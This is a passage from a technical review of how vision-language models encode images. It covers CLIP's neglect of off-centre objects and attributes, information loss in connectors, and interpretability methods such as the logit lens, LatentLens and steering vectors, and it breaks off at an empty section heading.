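Properties other than size also affect an object's weight in the image vector. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 CLIP-family models on photographs of an object on, under or beside a piece of furniture. For a photograph of a pot and a chair, for example, each model chose from "a pot", "a chair", "a pot and a chair" and an unrelated option. Chew and colleagues counted the "on" photographs as central, because the smaller object is then near the middle, and the others as off-centre.

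All 17 models did worse on the off-centre photographs. The smallest gap was 17.5 points, for the larger of two OpenAI models (94.2% against 76.7%), and the largest was 56 points, for a version of EVA-02 (89.5% against 33.5%). Unequal weights can explain why a model would score an incomplete caption above a complete one. If an image vector contains 0.98 of "chair" and 0.20 of "pot", its similarity is 0.98 with a caption containing only "chair" and 0.83 with a caption that weights both equally.

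An object under a table may also be darker or partly hidden, so Chew and colleagues built a second test without this problem. They placed small pictures from standard image collections on textured backgrounds and changed only the pictures' position. Accuracy was still lower near the edge in the two models whose results they plot.

They traced the problem to the step that produces the summary vector. For one pair of photographs, they broke CLIP's vectors down into weighted lists of words. "Dog" was among the strongest concepts, behind "table", when the dog was in the centre, but it was missing from the list when the dog was at the edge. In attention maps of other examples, the class token concentrated on the middle of the image, while other tokens still attended to objects further out. This suggests that the encoder detects these objects but loses them when it condenses the image. If so, a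 generative model that receives a vector for every patch could avoid this loss.

As a remedy, Chew and colleagues drew red boxes around objects that a separate detector had found. This raised the off-centre accuracy of the EVA-02 model from 33.5% to 73.5% but lowered that of OpenAI's smaller model from 31.9% to 21.8%. They report more consistent improvement from stopping the class token from attending to itself in the last layer and scaling up its attention to the patches. This keeps the ratio of attention between central and outer patches the same, so uneven attention in the last layer cannot be the whole explanation. The class token may already carry too much central content from earlier layers.

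Wu and Albreiki reached a different result for images. They divided each image into seven segments, kept one, filled the rest with CLIP's average colour and moved the kept segment to different positions. In Long-CLIP, five of the seven segments worked best near the beginning or end of the sequence of positions, and the advantage was stronger at the beginning. The middle of an ordinary photograph contained the most useful content, but moving other content there did not help.

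The two studies may differ because of what surrounds the object. A segment on a plain background is the only object in the image, whereas the pot shares the image with a chair in the middle. This cannot fully explain the difference, because Chew and colleagues' small pictures had only a texture around them. For ordinary photographs, Chew and colleagues' first test is probably the better guide, since it leaves the image intact. Wu and Albreiki's result shows that position can affect the vector in ways that do not follow from where photographers usually put their subjects. Training with captions seems to contribute to this, because a standard image classifier had similar accuracy wherever Wu and Albreiki put a segment, while the accuracy of a CLIP model with the same type of image encoder varied with position.

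### Category names over descriptions

CLIP also gives more weight to the name of an object than to a description of it. Xue, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees*, compared prompts such as "a photo of a bird" with descriptions such as "a red beak and striped wings". Average accuracy was 78.24% with names and 24.31% with descriptions. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because many species have a red beak and striped wings, so a person could not always identify the category from such a description either.

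A second test, by Xue and colleagues, avoids this difficulty by keeping the name in the prompt and changing the description. It compared matching prompts, such as a bird with a red beak, with mismatched ones, such as a bird with blue wheels. On average over six datasets, a wrong description lowered the similarity score by 0.23, while a wrong name lowered it by 5.91. The scores appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100. If so, at a temperature of 0.01, the right name would be about 370 times as likely as the wrong one, but the right description only about 1.3 times as likely. For photographs of flowers, the mismatched descriptions scored slightly higher than the matching ones.

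A language model wrote the descriptions for whole categories, so some may not have fitted the individual photographs. Even so, an encoder should easily reject a description of a bird with wheels. Written words in an image can also influence an encoder more than the object shown.

### Captions that leave things out

Schrodi and colleagues attribute the preference for objects over attributes to information imbalance, meaning that images contain more information than their captions. A photograph of a dog shows its colour, its posture, the grass and the weather, but the caption may be only "my dog in the park". The image encoder has to produce a vector that matches the caption without access to the caption's text. It does this best by giving the most weight to what captions usually include, which is the object, and less to details they often omit. Schrodi and colleagues also attribute the modality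 gap to this imbalance.

They measure object bias by checking what makes two images similar:

object bias = ½ [ (s⁺obj − s⁻obj) − (s⁺att − s⁻att) ]

Here, s⁺obj is the average similarity between images that show the same object, and s⁻obj is the average between images that show different objects. The other two terms are defined the same way for attributes. Suppose sharing an object raises similarity from 0.4 to 0.7, while sharing an attribute raises it from 0.45 to 0.55. The bias is then ½ (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.1. A negative value would mean that sharing an attribute raises similarity more than sharing an object does.

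Most of the 98 models that Schrodi and colleagues examined had a positive value. The attribute words they counted in LAION's captions were more frequent than the object words, so they argue that what matters is how likely a caption is to mention something when the image shows it. For example, "red" may be a common word overall even though most captions of red objects leave it out.

To test this, they trained small CLIP models on images of handwritten digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. The digit was the object, and these five properties were its attributes. Every caption named the digit, but the number of attributes it mentioned ranged from one to five. The images stayed the same. As the captions mentioned more attributes, both the object bias and the modality gap shrank, and accuracy improved. In another experiment, they changed which property the captions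 always mentioned. When this was colour, for example, the model became biased towards colour instead of the digit.

Because only the captions changed, this is strong evidence that they contribute to the bias, but they do not fully explain it. In a further test, the bias was between 0.25 and 0.41 when the captions mentioned attributes only some of the time. When they mentioned all of the attributes, some preference for the digit remained, with a bias between 0.14 and 0.22.

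It is less certain how much of this applies to models trained on web data, because the digit captions used a vocabulary of only 26 words and each image contained a single object. To check their explanation on real images, Schrodi and colleagues trained three models on about nine million web images, with captions kept whole, cut to a half or cut to a quarter. The modality gap was smaller with fuller captions, but the researchers do not report these models' object bias. Cutting a caption removes objects as well as attributes, so it would not cleanly test that bias. The claim that incomplete captions make web-trained models favour objects is plausible, but the causal evidence for it comes from the digit experiments.

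The account might extend to size and position, since people probably mention a large object in the middle of a photograph more often than a small one at the edge. The digit experiments cannot test this because no objects compete for a mention, and the captions listed their words in random order. Abbasi and colleagues add a mathematical reason why an encoder might neglect some content. They show that, in an idealised case with a very large number of independent features, both encoders can ignore a fixed number of them with almost no increase in the contrastive loss, because the remaining features are enough to tell the right caption from the others in the batch. Their proof does not predict which features a real encoder will drop.

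More complete captions may not be enough to make a model recognise attributes well. Across the 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found no clear relation between object bias and accuracy on attributes such as an object's condition or a shoe's material. Models that recognised objects better also tended to recognise attributes better. A lower object bias alone is therefore a poor reason to choose one model over another for a task that depends on such details.

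## What the connector keeps and loses

LLaVA's connector passes a vector for every image patch to the language model, so information about an object that CLIP's summary vector underrepresents may still reach the model. Other connectors condense the image before passing it on.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, examined three open models with different connectors. In all three, the encoder supplies 576 vectors per image:

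| Model | Connector | Vectors in | Vectors out | Connector parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | MLP | 576 of length 1,024 | 576 of length 4,096 | 21 million |
| Idefics2 | Resampler | 576 of length 1,152 | 64 of length 4,096 | 743 million |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Patch merger | 576 of length 1,280 | 144 of length 3,584 | 45 million |

LLaVA's two-layer MLP converts each patch's vector separately. Qwen2.5-VL's patch merger combines the vectors of four neighbouring patches, then uses a two-layer MLP to turn them into one visual token. Idefics2's resampler uses attention to give each of its 64 learned vectors a weighted mix of information from all 576 patches. Having fewer visual tokens saves computation in the language model, but each token has to represent more of the image.

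LLaVA's connector produces four times as many numbers as it receives, so it does not have to discard anything for lack of space. Qwen2.5-VL's connector produces 30% fewer numbers than it receives, and Idefics2's produces 60% fewer. This reduction may lose little information about a clear sky, where neighbouring patches look alike, but more about a page of small print.

Some details may never reach the connector. *TGIF* (2026) notes that most LLaVA-style connectors use only one late layer of the encoder, typically the second-to-last, which limits the language model's access to finer visual detail from earlier layers.

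### When a change is a loss

Researchers use "information loss" to mean several things. A detail may be impossible to recover from the connector's output by any method, or it may be recoverable but in a form that the language model has difficulty reading. Li and colleagues also count changes in the distances between images, although they acknowledge that these may not be losses in the strict sense.

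A connector can change the distances between images without losing information. Suppose an encoder describes images with two numbers, and image A is at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 2). A's nearest neighbour is B. If a connector multiplies the first number by three, B moves to (3, 0) and C becomes the nearest neighbour. Dividing the first number by three restores the original positions, so no information has been lost.

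If the connector has removed the digits on a price tag, no language model can read them from its output, but if the digits are still there and only hard to extract, training the language model further might help.

### Comparing neighbours before and after

To measure changes in distance, Li and colleagues averaged each image's vectors into one, both before and after the connector. They then found the k most similar images in each case and calculated the share that stayed the same:

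overlap(x, k) = |N_before(x, k) ∩ N_after(x, k)| / k

Here, N_before(x, k) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of image x before the connector, and N_after(x, k) is the set after it. If an image's three nearest neighbours are A, B and C before the connector and A, C and D after it, two of the three are the same, so the overlap is 2/3.

On three collections of images, the overlap was around 50% for LLaVA and Idefics2, with a maximum of 61.6% for LLaVA. The abstract gives a range of 40 to 60% for the share of neighbours that change, but Qwen2.5-VL lost nearly 90%.

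The figures depend on the method used to compare images. In a check with vectors of LLaVA's dimensions, the overlap for ten neighbours was 0.55 with averaged vectors, but 0.38 with the full set of vectors, scaled to equal length and compared by inner product. This difference is about as large as some that Li and colleagues report between models, although they consider the effect of the comparison method minimal.

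To find out whether the new neighbours were worse, they used photographs of 200 bird species. Recall at 1 is the percentage of photographs whose nearest neighbour shows the same species:

| Model | Neighbour overlap | Recall at 1 before connector | Recall at 1 after connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.40 | 8.34 | 6.16 |
| Idefics2 | 0.39 | 13.10 | 10.87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.08 | 4.23 | 10.65 |

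Qwen2.5-VL kept the fewest neighbours but was the only model whose retrieval improved, so a connector can reorder neighbours without harming retrieval. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Qwen's recall at 1 rose only from 6.83 to 8.26 when measured with inner products instead of distances. LLaVA and Idefics2 got worse on both measures.

A connector receives only the encoder's output, so it cannot add information about the bird. Qwen's connector must have rearranged existing information so that photographs of the same species ended up closer together. Li and colleagues suspect this happened because Qwen's developers kept training the encoder with the rest of the model, whereas LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen. When encoder and connector learn together, the encoder's output need not be well organised, as long as the connector can use it.

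Within each model, photographs that kept more of their neighbours tended to have better retrieval, but the correlation was only about 0.1 for LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL and 0.3 for Idefics2.

### Reconstructing the encoder's output

The second test by Li and colleagues asks whether the original patch vectors can be recovered. For each model, they trained a separate network on COCO photographs to predict the encoder's vectors from the connector's output. The error for a patch is

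error = ‖v − v̂‖²

where v is the encoder's vector for the patch and v̂ is the reconstruction. Unlike the overlap, this gives a separate result for each part of the image.

On COCO test images, the average error was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. Li and colleagues standardised the vectors before training, so a network that always predicted the average vector should have an error of about 1, assuming that the reported errors are averaged over the numbers in each vector. Qwen's network had an average error of 1.069 on all five image collections, which suggests that it learned almost nothing. Its high error is therefore weak evidence that Qwen's connector destroys the most information, and the connector's output was good enough to improve bird retrieval.

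A low reconstruction error is more informative. LLaVA's connector changed about half of each image's neighbours, but a three-layer network could recover most of the variation in the encoder's vectors. The connector therefore seems mainly to rearrange information rather than remove it, although the small remaining error could include details that matter for some questions.

True loss is the error that would remain with the best possible reconstruction network, so any network that researchers train gives only an upper limit on it. This limit can be well above the true loss. On photographs from VizWiz, a collection of pictures and questions from blind and low-vision people, the error for the same LLaVA connector was 0.050 with a 27-million-parameter MLP and 0.237 with a 40-million-parameter transformer. Li and colleagues used an MLP for LLaVA but transformers for the other two models, so the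 comparison between models is unfair. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the connector's losses from the limitations of the reconstruction network.

They also tried to reconstruct the images from LLaVA's vectors. The pixel error was 0.213 with vectors from before the connector and 0.244 with those from after it, but they considered the experiment inconclusive, partly because the image generator may have limited the result.

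### Reconstruction errors and wrong answers

If reconstruction errors reflect missing information, they should be larger where the model makes mistakes. Li and colleagues tested this on captions using CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones. LLaVA scored 87.0 on the quarter of COCO images with the lowest reconstruction error and 74.0 on the quarter with the highest. For Idefics2, the scores were 66.1 and 40.8. Across individual images, however, the correlation between error and caption score was only −0.08 for LLaVA and −0.21 for Idefics2, and there was none for Qwen2.5-VL.

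The VizWiz questions come with masks that mark the part of the photograph containing the answer. In LLaVA, larger errors inside the marked area were associated with less accurate answers, while larger errors elsewhere were associated with slightly more accurate ones. In Idefics2, larger errors anywhere in the image were associated with less accurate answers. Qwen2.5-VL again showed no clear relation. In one example, LLaVA was asked for the fifth number in a photograph and answered "18" instead of "8". Some of the patches showing the 8 were among the ten with the largest errors.

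LLaVA's pattern fits the idea that the connector loses details the question requires. But small or blurred lettering is also difficult for the encoder and the language model, so it could cause both the reconstruction error and the wrong answer. Patching in visual tokens from a clearer photograph of the same digit would help test the cause. The abstract's claim that areas of high loss "reliably predict" failures is too strong, because one of the three models shows no such relation.

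Even a perfect reconstruction would not guarantee a correct answer. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a model that answers questions about book covers. The model correctly named the author Robert C. Atkins although his name was unreadable in the image reconstructed from its visual tokens. For another cover, the reconstruction clearly showed the title "Banksy in New York", but the model answered incorrectly. These examples come from encoders that turn images into discrete codes, not from connectors. With connectors too, though, a reconstruction network and a language model read the same input, and one can succeed where the other fails.

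Another problem is that a reconstruction network may fill in typical details from its training data. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) addresses this by training its network only on real-world images and testing it on counterfactual ones, so the network is less likely to reproduce an unusual detail from its training data. The network reconstructs images from the visual tokens at the language model's last layer, so if the unusual detail appears in the reconstruction, it must have passed through the connector.

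### Making information easier or harder to read

In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) trained linear probes to identify 708 kinds of object in greyscale images. One model they tested was mPLUG-Owl, whose developers had further trained the CLIP encoder as part of the whole model. The probes did much worse on this encoder than on the original CLIP. Accuracy was substantially higher directly after the connector, which resembles BLIP-2's Q-Former, and changed only slightly after the language model's first layer.

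The connector cannot create information about the object, so the encoder's output must already have contained that information in a form that a linear probe could not use. Chen and colleagues describe their results as consistent with "reformatting rather than removal". However, their probes received an average over all patches, while the connector had access to each patch separately, so some of the improvement may come from a better way of combining patches. Further training also does not always make the encoder harder to probe. In PaliGemma, another model they studied, the probes did about as well on the trained encoder as on the original.

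Other information becomes harder to read. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of objects in an image. Accuracy was 100% in the encoders of all three models tested but lower in the language models' layers, which the paper interprets as a possible inefficiency in the hand-off between encoder and language model. This does not prove that the connector loses the coordinates, because, as *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) points out, a language model can transform information that is not linearly readable in the visual tokens and make it readable at the final token.

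If the connector causes a failure, a better connector should fix it. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) tests this on models that had become very poor at locating objects. Replacing a two-layer MLP connector with a three-layer one largely restored this ability in a model with the ViTDet-L encoder, but hardly helped a model with the VMamba-B encoder. The connector was therefore probably the main problem in the first model but not in the second.

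Another approach is to improve the visual tokens after the connector. Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, added features of rare objects to the visual tokens and names of likely objects to the prompt, without retraining the model. LLaVA could then identify a bollard that it had mistaken for a traffic light. The added features came partly from a second vision model, so the improvement does not show that LLaVA's connector had lost anything.

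### Which way of compressing works better

The most direct comparison of connector designs comes from Fang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLaVA-UHD v4*. They trained models with either a resampler or an MLP that merges neighbouring patches. The encoder, language model, training data and number of visual tokens were the same for both. These are the average scores on eight benchmarks:

| Reduction in visual tokens | Training examples | Resampler | Patch-merging MLP |
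|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 4 million | 67.3 | 70.6 |
| 4-fold | 8 million | 66.6 | 73.3 |
| 16-fold | 4 million | 67.5 | 68.2 |
| 16-fold | 8 million | 69.4 | 70.6 |
| 16-fold | 16 million | 72.1 | 72.5 |

Patch merging did better than the resampler in every setting, with a lead of 0.4 to 6.7 points. The largest difference on a single benchmark was on OCRBench, which tests reading text. With a 4-fold reduction and 8 million examples, patch merging scored 83.6 and the resampler scored 68.7.

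Compression lowers performance even with patch merging. With 8 million examples, going from 4-fold to 16-fold compression lowered patch merging's average score by 2.7 points. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the loss from 4-fold compression as slight, but this is the developers' assessment of their own models.

The resampler's average rose from 66.6 to 69.4 when it produced a quarter as many visual tokens. The larger set of tokens was probably harder to learn to produce or to read, since a shortage of space for information cannot explain this result. Fang and colleagues attribute the resampler's difficulties to its lack of a fixed layout. A merged token always represents the same small area of the image, whereas a resampler has to learn from data which parts of the image each output should represent. This would explain why the gap was smallest in the setting with the most training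 data. *MS-Resampler* (2026) also found benefits from local structure. Its resampler that combined small, medium and large areas of the image had better average results than the alternatives tested, including those that used mostly small or mostly large areas.

Earlier studies disagreed about how much the connector's design matters. According to Fang and colleagues, Honeybee attributed large gains to connectors that preserve location, while MM1 found that the type of connector hardly mattered compared with image resolution and the number of visual tokens. The new results suggest that both could be right under different conditions, since the design mattered a great deal at 4-fold compression but very little at 16-fold with enough training data.

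## What visual tokens represent inside the language model

A language model trained on text can describe a photograph without further training, even though the connector's vectors for that photograph match no entry in the model's lookup table of words. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained only the connector, keeping the vision encoder and the language model frozen, and the resulting models still wrote reasonable captions. The connector must therefore produce vectors that the language model's existing layers can process.

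### Words decoded from image patches

Neo and colleagues first tested where LLaVA-1.5 holds information about an object. They selected 4,318 photographs in which the model identified a small object correctly but failed once noise covered it, so it could not have been guessing from the rest of the scene. They then replaced some visual tokens with an average token and asked the model to describe the image. Replacing the tokens at the object's position, about 13 per image, removed the object from 33% of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Replacing the adjacent tokens as well, about 33 tokens in total, removed it from 72%. Information about an object is therefore concentrated in the tokens at and around its position.

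When the logit lens was applied to each layer of LLaVA, the visual tokens increasingly decoded to words for what their patches showed as the layers progressed, although training never directly rewarded this. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), tokens inside a plate are uninformative in the early layers but decode to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward.

In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), image patches in layers 26 to 28 decoded to commas, "a" and "in" under the logit lens. Once a component common to text vectors was removed, the same patches decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". The image content was present, but this stronger component had hidden it.

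Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, use the logit lens to map how strongly each image patch predicts a word such as "cat". They report that these maps often work poorly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL, and suggest this happens because image information spreads from the visual tokens to the text tokens. This can't be the whole explanation, because copying information to a text token does not remove it from the visual token, and visual tokens receive nothing from text that comes after them.

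A simpler reason is that the model predicts its answer from the final token, so the last layer's output at the visual tokens has no effect on the answer. Ordinary training therefore gives the model no reason to make that output decodable. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki add a reason with an extra training loss:

loss = average of −log p("cat") over patches inside the cat's box + average of −log(1 − p("cat")) over patches outside it

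This training produced sharper maps and reportedly fewer hallucinations. But because the model was trained to produce the maps, they are poor evidence of what the original model's visual tokens contained.

The logit lens is also limited because it converts a vector into a prediction of the next word. In an example from Krojer and colleagues, it decoded an image patch containing the written word "couch" as "potato", which is a plausible next word but not what the patch shows. The tuned lens, which corrects each layer before decoding, does not solve this problem because it is trained to match the last layer's output, which at a visual token is a poor guide to the image. In one of their models, 34% of visual tokens were interpretable with the logit lens and 25% with the tuned lens.

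### Comparing visual tokens with words in context

Krojer and colleagues propose LatentLens, a method that compares visual tokens with the vectors that the language model computes for words in context. To collect these vectors, they ran about three million short image descriptions from the Visual Genome dataset through each language model and stored vectors from eight layers, with up to 20 examples per vocabulary entry at each layer. The vector for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" differs from the lookup-table entry for "clocks" because the layers have added information from the words before it.

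They then took a visual token's vector from any layer and calculated its cosine similarity with every stored vector, including those from other layers. The five most similar vectors, each with its word and the phrase around it, describe the token. For example, a patch showing a building matched "stories" in "building with many stories", where the context shows that the word refers to floors.

Krojer and colleagues tested 15 models. They built nine by connecting each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B) to each of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). DINOv2 was trained on images without text. The other six were existing models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL.

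GPT-5 judged the results from the image with the patch marked and the five closest words, without their phrases. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something in the patch, was conceptually related to it, or named something elsewhere in the image. This rule is lenient, since a patch of sky could pass if one of its five words named a tree elsewhere in the image. However, only about 12% of tokens passed when the connector had barely begun training, so leniency does not explain the much higher pass rates after training. GPT-5 also agreed with the researchers' judgements in 84.4% of 1,020 cases.

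| Method | Compares visual tokens with | Interpretable tokens by layer, nine trained models | Average, all 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix | Lookup-table entries | OLMo 34–62%, Llama 3 20–50%, Qwen2 under 20% | 32% |
| Logit lens | Output directions for words | Under 25% in lower layers; 60–80% for OLMo at layers 24 and 30 | 24% |
| LatentLens | Words in context | 60–85% in almost all layers; about 53% at the last layer for some OLMo models | 68% |

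Each percentage for a single model and layer comes from 100 patches, so its margin of error is about nine points. The gap between LatentLens and the other methods in the early layers is far larger than that.

LatentLens found that 86% of visual tokens were interpretable in Molmo-7B-D and 55 to 62% in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. The averages were only 33 to 35% in two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL (32 billion parameters) and LLaVA-NeXT (34 billion), so the abstract's claim that most visual tokens are interpretable in all models and layers is too strong. Krojer and colleagues do not know why results for larger models are less consistent, so it is risky to extend the findings to still larger ones.

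Visual tokens entering the first layer were usually most similar to text vectors from the middle of the network, often layer 8 or 16. The connector thus seems to produce something like a word that the language model has already partly processed, which helps explain how the model can use input that matches no word. When the language model was frozen, visual tokens then changed little. Their similarity to their own input vectors often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, whereas for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. In Qwen2-VL, whose developers also trained the language model, visual tokens changed much more.

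*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) describes a disagreement between studies that find images and text aligned in the early layers and studies that find alignment only from the middle layers. The paper's own decoding method supports early alignment, as does LatentLens. The logit lens works best near the output, so it would tend to detect alignment late even if it was present from the start.

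### Does a close neighbour show what the model uses?

Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that what LatentLens describes affects the model's answers. They tried setting either the more interpretable or the less interpretable tokens to zero and comparing the effect on captions, but considered the results too preliminary to publish.

The closest text vectors describe visual tokens only partially. In several models, the similarities between visual tokens at layer 16 and their closest text vectors clustered around two values, one below 0.2 and one just under 0.4. At a similarity of 0.4, the text vector's direction accounts for only 16% of the visual token's squared length. The description leaves out the other 84%, which the model could be using. The descriptions can also change when the model is retrained. When Krojer and colleagues retrained one connector with a different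 random seed, only about half of the five closest words stayed the same, although the share of interpretable tokens hardly changed.

A model can have interpretable visual tokens and still describe images poorly. The models with DINOv2 had about as many interpretable tokens as the others, but their captions scored 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 to 7.1.

The ablations by Neo and colleagues show that LLaVA needs the tokens around an object to identify it, but they remove everything in those tokens, not just the part that resembles a word. Krojer and colleagues suggest the more specific test of moving a visual token towards a different text neighbour and checking whether the answer changes to match. Until someone does this systematically, LatentLens is good evidence that the information is present in a word-like form, but weak evidence that the model uses it in that form.

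### How earlier text changes visual tokens

In all the results so far, visual tokens depend only on the image, but text placed before the image can change them. Some models, such as LLaVA, require the image to come first, but Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 accept text before it. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) used these two models to test whether a question changes how the image is represented. The results below are for Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

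Song and colleagues used images of a few simple objects of different colours and shapes, such as a red heart and a green triangle. The text before the image asked how many objects had a certain property, whether any object had it, or what was next to a particular object. For each task, they trained linear probes on 1,000 images to predict from an object's visual tokens whether the question was about that object. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers.

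Without a question, the probes stayed at chance in every layer. The correct label depends on the question, so the probes could have beaten chance only if the labels were predictable from the images alone. A more informative control used a text that described every object in the image but asked nothing. The probes stayed at chance here too, so mentioning an object is not enough to mark it as relevant.

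To find out whether this marking affects answers, they computed a steering vector, a direction that they could add to the activations:

v = average(object's tokens when the question is about it) − average(the same object's tokens when it is not)

They scaled v to length one. In one example, the image had one green shape and the question was "How many green shapes are there?" Adding a multiple of v to a blue cross should change the answer from 1 to 2, and subtracting it from the green shape should change the answer to 0. On images the model had originally answered correctly, these edits changed the answer as intended in about 60% of cases for counting and almost always for the other two tasks. A random vector of the same length did consistently worse.

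At high strengths, random vectors could also change 1 to 0 or "yes" to "no", probably because damaging the representation of an object is enough to make the model miss it. Song and colleagues therefore kept the steering strength below the level at which random vectors began to succeed. Making the model count an extra object is stronger evidence than making it miss one, because damage alone would not make it count a blue cross as green. Vectors from one task usually worked in another, though the one from the spatial task did not transfer well to counting. Vectors computed from the simple images also worked on 100 real photographs.

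The question also changed how strongly the visual tokens represented colour and shape. To measure this, Song and colleagues computed a direction for each attribute from images without text. The direction for "red", for example, is the average vector of red objects minus the average vector of all objects. Text asking the model to focus on shape increased the visual tokens' components along the correct shape directions, and text about colour did the same for colour. When the question was about the object to the left of a blue square, the visual tokens represented that object's colour and shape more strongly in the late layers. Components along the directions for attributes absent from the image changed little.

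To test whether these late changes matter, they froze the relevant object's visual tokens from a given layer onward. This reduced the gap between the logits of the correct colour and another object's colour, whichever layer they started from. However, freezing blocks every update to those tokens, not just the strengthening of attributes. It also lowered the model's confidence in the right answer, which is a weaker effect than changing the answer. The causal evidence is therefore better for the marking of relevant objects than for the strengthening of their attributes.

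These findings give developers a reason to test prompts that put the question before the image. Song and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which text before the image modestly improved performance on three visual tasks. If a user uploads a photograph and then asks about it, earlier parts of the conversation can change the photograph's visual tokens, but the question cannot.

### When the vision encoder supplies less context

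Visual tokens also receive information from one another inside the language model, which could help compensate for weaknesses in CLIP's image encoder. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, using parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. A small patch of fur is hard to identify as an ear without seeing the rest of the cat, so the task requires information from other patches.

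They used 567 photographs with 2,840 marked parts. For each part, they applied the logit lens to its visual tokens and found how high the right word ranked in the vocabulary:

score = 1 − log(rank) / log(vocabulary size)

With a vocabulary of 32,000 words and word fragments, rank 1 gives a score of 1, rank 8 about 0.8 and rank 179 about 0.5. Each part took the score of its best-scoring patch. LLaVA-1.5 13B's average score ranged from 0.82 for parts of people to 0.92 for parts of cows. For most parts, scores were already relatively high at the first layer. This is compatible with the logit lens's poor early results in *LatentLens*, because a word can rank in the top few hundred without being in the top five.

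Takishita and colleagues then used attention knockout to separate the part's patches from the rest of the image. In the vision encoder, this blocked attention in both directions. In the language model, it stopped the part's tokens from receiving information from earlier visual tokens. Blocking attention only in the language model lowered the scores slightly, so the encoder normally supplies most of the necessary context. Blocking it in both places caused a large drop, but blocking it only in the encoder left the scores much closer to normal. The language model can therefore rebuild much of the missing context, although it hardly needs to in ordinary runs.

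Recovery depended on the size of the language model and on how many encoder layers were blocked. When only the last six of the encoder's 24 layers were blocked, LLaVA-1.5 13B recovered almost completely, but the 7-billion-parameter models did not. As more encoder layers were blocked, the right words rose in rank at later layers of the language model, which fits the idea that the language model was doing processing the encoder had not finished.

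The language model could not recover everything. Takishita and colleagues attribute this to basic visual processing in the encoder's first six layers, but their results suggest that the middle layers matter more. Blocking only the last 18 layers was almost as harmful as blocking all 24. If the first six layers supplied what the language model could not recover, leaving them intact should have helped more.

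These experiments support a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. Blocking attention weakens the encoder artificially, and recovery from it does not show that the language model can correct CLIP's ordinary weaknesses, such as difficulty telling similar objects apart. The scores also measure how well the logit lens can decode a part, not whether the model answers questions about it correctly. One comparison does involve an ordinary weakness, CLIP's bias towards large objects. Larger parts were generally easier to identify with CLIP's own text encoder, but size made little difference in LLaVA. This suggests that the patch vectors contain information about small parts that CLIP's image-text matching does not use.

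### Features shared by images and text

Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to check whether the same feature responds to both images and text. In contrastive encoders, most features were active for only images or only text. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) examined the language model of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5. Their autoencoder decomposes the activations at layer 24 into 131,072 features, and they analysed the first 5,000.

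For each feature, Lanza and colleagues found the five samples that activated it most at the visual tokens and the five that activated it most at the text tokens. They then used a larger model, LLaVA-72B, to describe what each group had in common. If a feature had two descriptions, they compared them using the text encoders of two contrastive models, CLIP and ALIGN. They counted the feature as joint if both encoders gave the descriptions a similarity above 0.8. Otherwise, they assigned it to the modality whose description fitted its samples better.

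This gave 2,291 textual features, 470 visual ones and 132 joint ones, so about 5% of the labelled features were joint. The number of joint features depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 249 features with two descriptions, 223 would count as joint at a threshold of 0.7, but only 23 at 0.9.

Lanza and colleagues introduce joint concepts with the example of a feature that combines an object in the image with an action or relation in the text. Their test would probably reject such a feature, because its two descriptions would differ. The test finds features that represent the same concept in both modalities, such as one that responds to both a picture of a dog and the word "dog".

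Other parts of the method could raise the count. LLaVA-72B received the question and answer when describing images, and the image when describing text, which could make the two descriptions more alike. Text tokens can also contain information from an earlier image, so a feature active at a text token may be responding to the image. The 5% figure, which comes from one layer of one model, could therefore be too high or too low.

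Lanza and colleagues also set one feature of each kind to 60, about 20 times the average activation, while the model wrote a story about a person. The joint feature seemed to change the story most, especially when the prompt included an image. One example of each kind, tested at such an extreme value, is too little evidence to conclude that joint features generally have more influence on what the model writes.

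## The routes from image to answer

The visual tokens at a dog's position may clearly represent "dog", but the model can answer "dog" only if that information reaches the final token. Salazar and colleagues distinguish two routes. On the direct route, the final token gets the information by attending to the visual tokens. On the text-mediated route, the information moves from the visual tokens to the query tokens, and then to the final token.

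The route affects how to interpret a model's attention. If the final token attends little to the visual tokens, the model may not be using the image, or the final token may be getting information about the image through the query tokens.

### Conflicting results from attention knockout

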